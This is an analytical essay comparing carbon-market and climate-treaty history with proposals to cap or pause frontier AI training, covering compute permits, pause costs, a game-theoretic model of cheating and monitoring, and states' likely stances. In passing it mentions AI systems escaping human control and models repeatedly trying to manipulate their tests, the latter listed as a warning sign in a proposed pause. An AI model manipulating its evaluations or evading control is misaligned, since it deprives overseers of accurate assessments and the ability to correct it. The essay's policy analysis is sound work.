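The EU started emissions trading for power stations and heavy industry in 2005. Governments gave companies too many free permits. When the first audited emissions figures showed this in 2006, the price collapsed from about €30 a tonne, and by the end of 2007 a permit cost a few cents. Companies could not save these permits for the next trading period, so any surplus was worthless.

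From 2008, companies in the EU carbon market could save permits for later use. Output fell in the recession, companies kept the permits they didn't need, and cheap foreign credits added to the surplus. By 2013 it had reached about 2 billion permits, more than a year's supply, and the price stayed low for years. The EU then lowered the cap faster, stopped accepting foreign credits after 2020 and moved surplus permits into a reserve. Emissions covered by the market have fallen by roughly 47 per cent, according to Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026). Cheaper wind and solar power and the recession account for part of that fall.

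The EU could repair its market because its members can change the rules by majority vote. Poland, which relied on coal power, challenged the market stability reserve in the EU's court and lost in 2018. Kyoto's members could not impose new rules on Russia, which could refuse to take part in another round.

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets countries continue to trade emissions cuts and sets up a new crediting programme under UN supervision to succeed the CDM. Every party now has a pledge, so selling cuts can make the seller's own pledge harder to meet. A country that emits 100 million tonnes and sells 5 million tonnes of cuts abroad must report 105 million against its pledge, so that two countries do not count the same cut.

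This is close to the Joint Implementation rule that required host countries to cancel an allowance, and it has the same weakness. A government that sets its pledge above what it expects to emit can sell false credits and still meet the pledge. A government with a strict pledge risks selling its cheapest cuts to foreigners and later having to meet its own pledge with expensive ones.

### Permits for training and for use

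Christoph proposes applying the European model to AI training. A regulator would decide which training runs are "high-stakes", using the amount of computation and other signs of capability, and set a total for all such runs in a given period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating.

The number of permits that a run needs would depend on its risk:

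permits needed = computation used × risk multiplier

If independent evaluators gave a careful developer a multiplier of 0.5, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for only half that amount. A careless developer with a multiplier of 2 would need four times as many permits for the same run. Developers would therefore save money by investing in safety.

The multiplier also lets the total amount of compute vary under a fixed number of permits. With permits for 10²⁷ FLOP, developers could perform 10²⁷ operations at a multiplier of 1, but twice as many if evaluators gave every system a multiplier of 0.5. This does no harm if the systems really are half as dangerous. But evaluators can't measure the risk of an untrained system the way they can count its operations, and developers would press them for low scores. The auditors of Joint Implementation were in much the same position. Christoph compares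 the multiplier to the risk weights that bank regulators use, and accepts that those involve gaming too.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would limit only inference, the computation that a finished model uses to answer its users. They think a cap on development would be harsh and unrealistic. Their aims are to save energy and to help small companies compete, and they say little about dangerous systems. Each company would receive free allowances of electric power according to the formula

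allowances = company's output × benchmark × assistance factor

A company's allowances equal its output multiplied by a benchmark and an assistance factor. Output is the number of FLOP the company uses, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. The assistance factor can be raised for clean energy or lowered as a penalty. If two companies each perform 100 units of computation, and the benchmark and assistance factor are both 1, each company gets 100 allowances. A company that needs 0.8 allowances per unit then has 20 left to sell, and one that needs 1.2 must buy 20.

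| | EU carbon market | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity limited | emissions from power stations, industry and some transport | high-stakes training runs | inference for consumers |
| Unit | one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent | computation, weighted by risk | electric power, converted into FLOP |
| Total | falls every year | fixed for each period | depends on companies' output |
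| First allocation | partly auctioned, partly free | auctioned | free |
| Saving unused permits | allowed since 2008 | not specified | allowed |
| Credits from outside | accepted until 2020 | none proposed | none proposed |

Bornstein and Bedi chose free allocation to prevent "AI leakage", their term for companies moving abroad to avoid paying. But if allowances rise with output, companies that double their computation receive twice as many, and the total has no limit. The EU also uses benchmarks, but it reduces free allowances when they would exceed a fixed amount. Without a similar limit, the proposal resembles the credit programmes that Bornstein and Bedi contrast with a cap. In those programmes, companies earn credits for beating a standard while the industry keeps growing.

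They also prove that companies would use less computation under their system. In their model a company gains from using *x* FLOP, with diminishing returns set by a constant *k*, and pays *a* for each one. It chooses

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

Once a company can sell unused FLOP at a price *b*, using one also means losing a sale, so its cost per FLOP rises from *a* to *a* + *b*. With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the company's compute use falls by half. But the proof takes the price as given. If a regulator hands out more allowances than companies want, *b* falls to zero and the reduction in use disappears, as happened with carbon allowances in Europe in 2007.

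A cap on inference is a poor way to slow the development of more capable systems, because it makes serving customers more expensive and could leave more chips free for training. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, instead suggest requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computation for outside customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap research that improves capabilities at 15 per cent of a company's computation. They roughly estimate that this would delay a runaway cycle of AI improving AI by a year if it began in January 2027. Both plans limit shares of each company's computation, and neither includes trading between companies.

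### What one unit buys

A market needs a unit that means the same thing to everyone, and computation has some advantages as that unit. Christoph points out that cloud companies already log and bill it by the hour, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that developers can measure it before training starts and that outsiders can verify it. Different chips do different amounts of work in an hour, so Larsen and Dean would convert all usage into hours on a standard chip. Sorting the work by purpose is harder. They would use both AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, and they admit that there are many borderline cases.

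A compute permit allows more capability as algorithms improve. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warned that developers would need less computation for the same result. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a permit would allow nine times as much capability after two years, whereas the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide does not grow at that rate. A regulator would therefore have to keep reducing the number of compute permits.

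Saving permits would therefore be much more dangerous than in a carbon market. A developer that kept ten permits for two years could do with them what required 90 when it got them. Regulators could make permits expire, or cut the face value of saved permits by two-thirds every year. Developers would then have less reason to wait, and might train earlier.

The size of a single run also matters. Four of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) set numerical thresholds, prohibiting training above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Each threshold limits a single run, so a developer that stays below it has nothing to sell. A tradable quota limits total computation, so a company could buy a thousand permits of 10²⁴ FLOP and combine them into one run of 10²⁷. A thousand tonnes of emissions do the same damage whether they come from one chimney or a thousand, but a thousand small models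 are probably less dangerous than one model trained with all their computation. A treaty that allowed trade would therefore still need a ceiling on each run.

Offset credits would be even harder to police. If a country could earn training permits by cancelling a planned data centre, inspectors would have to decide whether anyone had really meant to build it. Governments might announce data centres just to earn permits by cancelling them, as chemical plants made waste gas to earn credits for burning it.

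### Who would buy the right to train

Christoph, like Bornstein and Bedi, describes a market for companies and does not divide the permits between countries, as a treaty would have to. Suppose two countries must together give up 100 units of planned training. The leading country loses more from each unit because its companies have better models and more customers. If the marginal losses are 2*q* for the leader and 0.5*q* for the follower, the figures are the same as for emissions. Under an equal split, each gives up 50 units. With trade, the leader gives up 20 and pays the follower 1,200 to give up 80. The leader appears to gain 900 and the follower 225.

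The leader now trains 30 units more than under the equal split and the follower 30 fewer, which widens the gap between them by 60 units. If the follower's loss of security is worth more than 3.75 for each added unit, it loses more than the 225 it gained. By contrast, when Japan bought emissions allowances from a formerly communist country, neither country became less able to defend itself.

A private market would leave this loss out of the price, which would stay at 40, because a Chinese laboratory selling its permits would count the revenue it gave up but not the effect on China's security. Governments trading directly could include the loss. If the follower valued its loss from each unit of the gap at 10, and the leader placed no value on a wider lead, only 22 units would change hands instead of 30. If the follower valued the loss at 37.5 per unit, there would be no trade. If the leader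 valued each unit of the gap as highly as the follower did, it would pay more and still buy all 30 units. On paper, this would fully compensate the follower, but it assumes that money can make up for military weakness, and few governments would accept such a payment from a rival.

The buyers of compute quotas would probably be American. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15 per cent. A lagging country might instead outbid the leader to catch up, but the leader's government would then have the same reason to stop the sale. President Trump has refused to slow American AI for China's sake, so he would be unlikely to let American companies sell China the right to train.

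Trade could do more to bring in countries without frontier developers. If a treaty gave each country training rights in proportion to its population, India would receive about 18 per cent of the total, more than its companies could soon use, and could sell the rest. Like the CDM, this would make membership profitable for countries with little to give up. Negotiators could avoid repeating Kyoto's mistake over surplus allowances by fixing the total first and then dividing it. But China would have reason to object if most of the rights sold went to American companies. If the treaty instead based rights on past computation, the United States would start with most of them and poorer countries would have nothing to sell.

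The nearest precedent for national quotas offered no such bargain. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI computing power to most of the world, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The caps restricted other countries but not the United States, and the Trump administration soon withdrew them.

A market inside one country would avoid transferring power abroad. American companies could trade permits among themselves under a national limit, and those that could most easily do without a large training run would sell to the rest. Trading would lower the cost of meeting a given limit for the American economy, but it would not even out the costs between the United States and China.

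## Falling clean-energy costs and the rising cost of an AI pause

Wind power, solar power and batteries have become much cheaper since the Kyoto negotiations, and many emissions cuts that were once expensive now cost little or even save money. The cost of an AI pause, by contrast, may be rising, because models are improving quickly and participants would give up more the later a pause began.

### Cheaper clean power

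These world averages come from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency. The electricity figures are the cost of building, financing and running a new plant, spread over all the power it will generate.

| Technology | Cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | $44 per megawatt-hour | −89% |
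| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | −71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt-hour | −63% |
| Large four-hour batteries, installed | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | −95% |

More than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. The effect on abatement costs follows from a simple formula:

cost per tonne avoided = (cost of clean power − cost of fossil power) ÷ emissions from fossil power

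Suppose power from a new gas plant costs $60 per megawatt-hour and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Building solar instead cost $850 per tonne avoided at the 2010 price of about $400 per megawatt-hour, but saves $40 per tonne at the 2025 price. Because solar panels produce nothing at night, they need batteries to supply power around the clock. With enough batteries to meet demand 95 per cent of the time, solar power at good sites costs up to $85 per megawatt-hour, or up to about $63 per tonne avoided. Replacing a gas plant that is already running costs more, because the owner has paid to build it and saves only the fuel and upkeep.

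Economists describe such price declines with a learning curve. The learning rate is the percentage by which the price falls each time the total amount ever installed doubles:

new price = old price × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

Dardour and colleagues estimate that each doubling of cumulative capacity lowers the full cost of installing solar power by 34 per cent and onshore wind by 25 per cent, percentages known as learning rates. In 2025 the world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar capacity, and new capacity cost $667 per kilowatt. One doubling would lower that to $440, and another to $291. At the 2025 pace of 511 gigawatts a year, the first doubling would take less than five years and the next more than nine, so costs would fall more slowly over time even if the learning rate stayed the same. Dardour and colleagues expect new solar capacity to cost $407 per kilowatt in 2030 and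 $351 in 2035.

The learning rate is uncertain. Our World in Data puts it at 20 per cent for solar panels alone. Some of the recent decline in prices came from a price war among Chinese manufacturers, who had built too many factories. Prices could rise again as factories close.

The average price of a battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. In 2026 it rose to $117, an increase of 5 per cent after inflation and only the second annual rise since 2010, as Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. The causes included strong demand for power storage, American tariffs and Chinese tax changes. The price is still 92 per cent below its 2010 level after inflation, and BloombergNEF expects it to start falling again, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack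 Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

Costs also remain uneven between countries, though the pattern differs from the one at Kyoto. Solar power costs $35 per megawatt-hour in India and $36 in China, but $65 in Germany. Poorer countries with unstable economies are at a disadvantage because nearly all the expense of a solar or wind farm comes at the start, when the builder has to borrow. After inflation, finance costs about 3 per cent a year in the safest markets and more than 10 per cent in the riskiest.

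### Whether states promised more

In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme, "intermediates" are states that are vulnerable to environmental damage but face high abatement costs. When those costs fall, they become "pushers" that demand strict rules. "Draggers", which face high costs but are less vulnerable, become only "bystanders", because cheap cuts remove their reason to resist but do not make them more vulnerable.

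Sprinz and Vaahtoranta classify countries by comparing each country's abatement costs with those of the others, which makes it hard to test the effect of a general fall in costs. If costs halve everywhere, a country with above-average costs will still be above average. They suggested fixing the dividing line by comparing costs across many kinds of pollution on one scale. A general fall in the cost of clean energy would then move countries from one group to another.

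Most countries in Rowan's study strengthened their Paris pledges while clean energy became cheaper. But Rowan linked the changes to their trading partners' pledges, and because clean energy became cheaper almost everywhere, the effect of price is hard to separate from that of imitation. There is also no good evidence that lower prices made countries join sooner. Nearly all joined the Paris Agreement within a few years, and because countries wrote their own pledges, even those with high costs had little reason to wait.

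Cheaper technology has affected what countries build more clearly than what they pledge. China installed nearly two-thirds of the world's new solar capacity in 2025 and three-quarters of its new wind capacity, yet it has pledged to cut emissions by only 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, when solar and wind power were far cheaper than when it first joined. In the standard coalition model, a state cuts emissions without a treaty once the cuts cost it less than they benefit it, so cheap technology may do more to reduce the need for pledges than to increase their number.

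Climate policy becomes more expensive for fossil-fuel exporters when substitutes improve. Suppose a carbon tax would reduce an exporter's oil sales by 5 per cent if drivers had no good alternative to petrol. The same tax might reduce sales by 20 per cent if electric cars were cheap. Exporters also lose sales to cheaper substitutes without any treaty. Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewable power replaced $480 billion of fossil-fuel purchases in 2025. Much of that was coal burned in China, so oil exporters lost far less. Batteries are a more direct threat to them because most oil goes into transport. The exporters' claims for compensation are therefore likely to grow as other countries' abatement costs fall.

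### The income lost in a pause

The cost of a pause depends on whether it stops only new training or also withdraws models already in use. If only new training stops, users lose nothing on the first day, because every existing model still works. The loss grows the longer they go without the better models that developers would have built. Withdrawing existing models reduces income at once.

Suppose the models in use add 1 per cent to national income, and each further year of progress would add another percentage point. The table gives the income lost by the end of a two-year pause.

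| Start of the pause | New training stops | Models in use are also withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| now | 2% | 3% |
| in three years | 2% | 6% |

Withdrawing models later is more expensive because people will be using better ones by then, but halting training later is more expensive only if progress speeds up. If each year of progress were worth two points by the time of the later halt, that halt would cost 4 per cent.

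METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled human. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours on harder tasks by November 2026. On that trend, a one-year halt beginning in March 2025 would have given up an increase from one hour to ten, while one beginning now would give up an increase from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a tenfold increase in their length does not mean a tenfold increase in income.

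Spending on AI is already large enough to affect other industries. Demand from data centres contributed to a shortage of gas turbines that roughly doubled the cost of building a gas-fired power station in the United States, according to Dardour and colleagues. This spending shows how much income companies expect from AI, but they may be wrong. Even if they are, investors who have already paid for data centres will count a halt as a loss, so they may oppose it.

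The cost of meeting Kyoto targets also rose in some countries as their emissions grew. Canada had to cut its emissions from 100 units in 1990 to 94, a cut of 6. By 2004 its emissions had grown to 127, so reaching 94 would have taken a cut of 33. If marginal cost rises linearly from zero, a cut 5.5 times as large costs about 30 times as much. A fixed compute cap would similarly become more expensive as the models it ruled out became more valuable.

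Better training methods would offset some of this cost, because developers could build more useful models without exceeding the cap. But those models could also be more dangerous, so the cap would cost less partly because it restrained developers less. Solar panels, by contrast, lower the cost of an emissions limit without weakening it.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response time

A pause may also become harder to sustain because a country has less time to respond if its rival cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. They agree to stop improving their AI models for 36 months while continuing safety research.

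If a follower cheats, it advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader's methods. Copying closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so gains from copying shrink as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that has stopped.

The countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore advance faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. The leader has the same amount of time to discover the cheating and respond.

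Each country values cooperation at 2.5, cheating without a response at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and the follower gets only the value of a race. With *m* as the average number of discoveries per month and *w* as the response window in months, the chance of escaping discovery is e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × e^(−*mw*)

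So *m* must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ *w*, or 0.383 ÷ *w*, where 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. A country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and each unit of monitoring costs it 27, so it will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 units. Cooperation is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions:

temptation to cheat ÷ response window ≤ monitoring ≤ gain from cooperating ÷ cost of monitoring

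| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Value of cooperation after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than a race, which has a value of 1.0.

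That date is illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without data on how governments value these outcomes. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| none | 18.9 |
| monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| the leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
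| computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| the follower has as much computing power as the leader | never possible |
| the follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible almost until the end of the pause. After month 31.8, the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up. The results also suggest that an agreement would last longer if it limited chip production as well as chip use, because growing computing power shortens the response window.

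In this model, a follower that cheats despite the minimum monitoring needed to deter it still has a 68 per cent chance of not being discovered in time. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take 0.19 units of monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

Gan also assumes that temporarily overtaking the leader is decisive. In the underlying simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still wins the race to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

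### What could offset the rising cost

Gan's payoffs stay fixed throughout the pause, so the result does not include the growing loss of income. If lost income lowered the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.3, then under the formulas the countries would need a response window of 10.9 months, and cooperation would fail within the first six months.

But the danger that a pause avoids may also grow. Gan puts the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 40 per cent. Raising that chance to 50 per cent lowers the value of racing from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes cooperation more attractive. If the value of cooperation also fell to 2.3, cooperation would last until about month 16, close to the original result.

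The agreement would be harder to sustain if AI were much more dangerous. At a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.4 to the leader, while waiting as the follower advances is worth 0.6. The leader would then not restart even if it discovered cheating, so the follower would have no reason to fear being caught. Gan finds this problem at the simulation's own estimate of an 80 per cent risk from a race. Cooperation then becomes possible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and ends at month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, the countries gain too little from cooperating, and with a 25 per cent risk from development at full speed, cooperation fails almost at once.

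Safety research could also shorten the pause that countries need. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent after a 12-month joint pause, 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. Most of the reduction comes in the first 12 months, when a pause costs least. These figures assume that the danger ends when one country reaches the most advanced stage of AI. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it also reaches that stage, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent.

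A shorter pause would also leave less time for cheating. Using Gan's catch-up times, if the countries had agreed on 24 months instead of 36, a follower that started cheating after about month 17 could not catch up before the leader was due to restart. If it started earlier, the response window would still be longer than the 6.9 months that cooperation requires.

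## Which states would resist an AI pause, and where the climate comparison fails

A government invited to join an AI pause would weigh what it would give up against the danger it sees in more capable systems. These two factors can therefore replace abatement cost and vulnerability in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's classification of states. Perceived danger is a better measure than vulnerability here because states differ less in their exposure to AI than in their exposure to climate change. Rising seas threaten Tuvalu far more than Switzerland, but an AI system that escaped human control could harm both.

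### Placing the states by cost and fear

| State or group | Pause cost | Fear its officials express | Class | Predicted stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | highest | low | dragger | refuses limits |
| China | high | moderate | intermediate | accepts limits only if its rival does |
| European Union | low, but rising | high | pusher | demands strict rules |
| Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands | high, through lost sales | low to moderate | draggers | resist, or ask for payment |
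| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | fairly high, through investments | low | draggers | resist |
| India | low now, higher later | low | bystander | cares more about access than limits |
| Other states without frontier developers | low | mixed | bystanders and some pushers | follow their partners |

These placements are rough judgements. The United States has most of the leading laboratories and about three-quarters of the computing power recorded in the main public dataset. Its president has compared warnings about AI to a hoax.

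China has about 15 per cent of that computing power. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies' models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Chinese officials express more concern than Trump does. The head of the Ministry of State Security has urged faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. In Washington, President Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

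The EU has few frontier developers to restrain. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the EU had made much of what Amodei proposed in September 2026 into law a year earlier. Those proposals would therefore add little to its costs. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, warned in September 2026 that AI could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible".

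If training halted, chip exporters would lose some sales, but companies would still need chips to run existing models. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, and Taiwan depends on them even more. The Gulf states have invested in both data centres and developers. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus with American partners, and an Abu Dhabi investment company owns part of OpenAI.

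India has no frontier developer but wants to build an AI industry. It stressed wider access to the technology when it hosted an international AI summit in February 2026. Many poorer countries share its concern about access. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports fears that limits on AI would stop less developed countries from catching up with larger economies.

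### What governments said and did

The EU's statements match what the classification predicts. In her annual address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen adopted Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" and argued that if the people developing the technology want to slow down, Europe should agree with them. In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promises to bring the main laboratories together to discuss pacing, and to work with like-minded partners on testing models and verifying compliance. Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and hoping for a global agreement after the American elections (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

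The EU's investment plans fit the prediction less well. At a summit in Dublin in November, von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, costing about €30 billion. The leaders also discussed AI safety but will not return to it until February 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Two weeks later, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)).

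A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). In the dataset cited above, all countries other than the United States and China have a combined share of about 10 per cent. But the gigafactory plan had stalled by the time of the Dublin summit, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*.

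Europe can support a slowdown and try to catch up without contradiction if the slowdown mainly restrains American companies, because it would lose little and gain time. Von der Leyen argued instead that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it. This was a marked change from 2025, when the Commission called European AI essential to the continent's independence (Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*). A better test of her position would be whether the EU accepted a ceiling on training in its own gigafactories, which it has not proposed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines".

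A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rejected Amodei's September essay when asked about it, condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". His response is weak evidence of whether China would accept equal limits, because the essay combined a slowdown with a block on chip sales to China and action against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). No American government has offered China a limit that would bind both countries.

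China suggested a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and Xi has called for a global governance framework, but neither proposal included a cap on training. The September summit left US-Chinese competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Either fear of advanced AI or a wish to write the rules could explain China's conduct so far.

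An earlier summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries supported it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The declaration limited nobody, so signing it required no more of a country than ratifying Kyoto required of one without a target. Britain is harder to classify. It set up the first government institute for AI safety, which suggests it is a pusher. It objected that the declaration was too vague about global governance and national security, and a pusher might reject a weak text for that reason.

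The predictions for chip exporters and the Gulf remain untested because nobody has asked these countries to accept a cap. South Korea brought a general AI law into force in January 2026, with safety duties for the largest models, but those duties do not reduce its chip sales. The table's correct predictions also deserve some caution, because its estimates of fear come from what officials say, which makes their speeches easy to predict. Laws and spending are a harder test, and by that test the EU does not yet look like a pusher.

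### Where emissions and AI differ

An emitter suffers little of the damage from each extra tonne it emits, but a reckless AI developer may be harmed by an accident it causes. Suppose two countries, each the other's only rival, are each deciding whether to start their own training run. A run would bring the country that starts it a gain of 100 but might cause an accident in which each country would lose 2,000.

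| Chance of an accident per run | Expected loss from a country's own run | Expected loss if both train | Outcome without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 40 | both train, and both gain |
| 4% | 80 | 157 | both train, and both lose |
| 10% | 200 | 380 | neither trains |

In this example, the two countries need a treaty only if the chance lies between about 2.5 and 5 per cent. Below that range, training is worth the risk, and above it each country has reason to stop on its own. The harm a country risks doing to itself therefore makes agreement easier, but only if governments believe in the danger. A president who thinks the chance is 1 per cent will see no need for a treaty, whatever the true figure is.

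The small number of leading developers also helps at first. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the dataset but produce less than half of the world's carbon dioxide, so an AI agreement could begin with two members where a climate treaty could not. But if training methods keep improving threefold each year, a country with one hundredth of the leaders' computing power could do in a little over four years what the leaders can do now. Other countries would have to join before then.

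Competition for power makes agreement harder, because money can't make up for lost military strength as easily as for lost income. Governments would also have reason to fight over the level of a cap, much as they fought over base years and accounting rules at Kyoto. A freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead, while a lower cap would shrink it.

A single violation could also do far more damage under an AI pause than under a climate treaty. Suppose each of ten members independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise. A climate treaty would then deliver, on average, 95 per cent of the promised cuts. If one forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe, an AI pause would protect its members only if all ten complied, and the chance of all ten complying is about 60 per cent. With only two members, the chance that both comply would be about 90 per cent.

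An AI pause is what economists call a weakest-link problem, because one country that breaks it may end the protection for everyone, including itself. A government that fears the technology is therefore less tempted to free ride. But a government that expects to win the race and survive is not deterred, and since its defection alone could undo the pause, agreement is harder overall.

Inspectors could easily check some parts of an AI agreement, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and researchers can improve training methods without leaving a visible trace. Inspections might also expose commercial and military secrets, which is less of a concern at coal plants.

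Climate agreements also allow more time to check compliance. Governments estimate carbon dioxide emissions mainly from fuel use, and an error of a few per cent discovered years later does little harm. In Gan's model of an AI pause, however, the leading country has about six to twelve months to discover cheating and respond. Compliance is therefore harder to check for AI, even though chips can be counted.

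### Paris, narrow deals or arms control

An article in Harvard International Review begins its case for a Paris-style agreement on AI with the wide participation that self-chosen pledges achieved after Kyoto. A broad agreement could also give rival powers a common forum, and the United States and China have already cooperated on UN resolutions on AI.

The article concedes much of the case against its proposal. States may hesitate to criticise others' weak pledges for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. The article also suggests that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate. According to the article, most experts who compare the two fields favour a scientific body like the IPCC over a treaty. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI.

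The speed of AI progress is a further difficulty. Governments renew their Paris pledges every five years. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR measured in 2026, it would grow about 100,000-fold between one pledge and the next. Governments could review their pledges more often, but any government could still pledge almost nothing.

Barrett proposed narrow, binding treaties for industries such as aluminium, backed by trade restrictions like those in the Kigali Amendment. He did not propose them for AI, but others have suggested similarly narrow limits on it.

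Shlomit Wagman, formerly a senior official in the international effort against money laundering, outlines a conditional pause in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026). The two countries need not agree on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither gains from losing control of its AI systems. They could agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, repeated attempts by models to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If those signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both sides would slow or stop specified work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, to deter it.

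According to Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI developers agree not to pass common capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone.

A narrow agreement is easier to negotiate, but a trigger of this kind would not affect rivals equally. The leading country would probably reach it first. If only that country had to stop, its rival could catch up, but if both had to stop, the rival would give up progress before reaching the dangerous level. Barrett's model also relies on willing countries starting without the others, which works for aluminium but not when one outsider could cause the disaster. The chemical companies restricted by the Montreal Protocol could sell substitutes, but nobody has a safe substitute for a more capable AI system.

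Other writers cite arms control as a precedent. Fauchet, an engineer at Vanderbilt University, points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and wants AI companies to agree on limits and a way to verify them before taking the agreement to governments. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as risks that governments have managed together.

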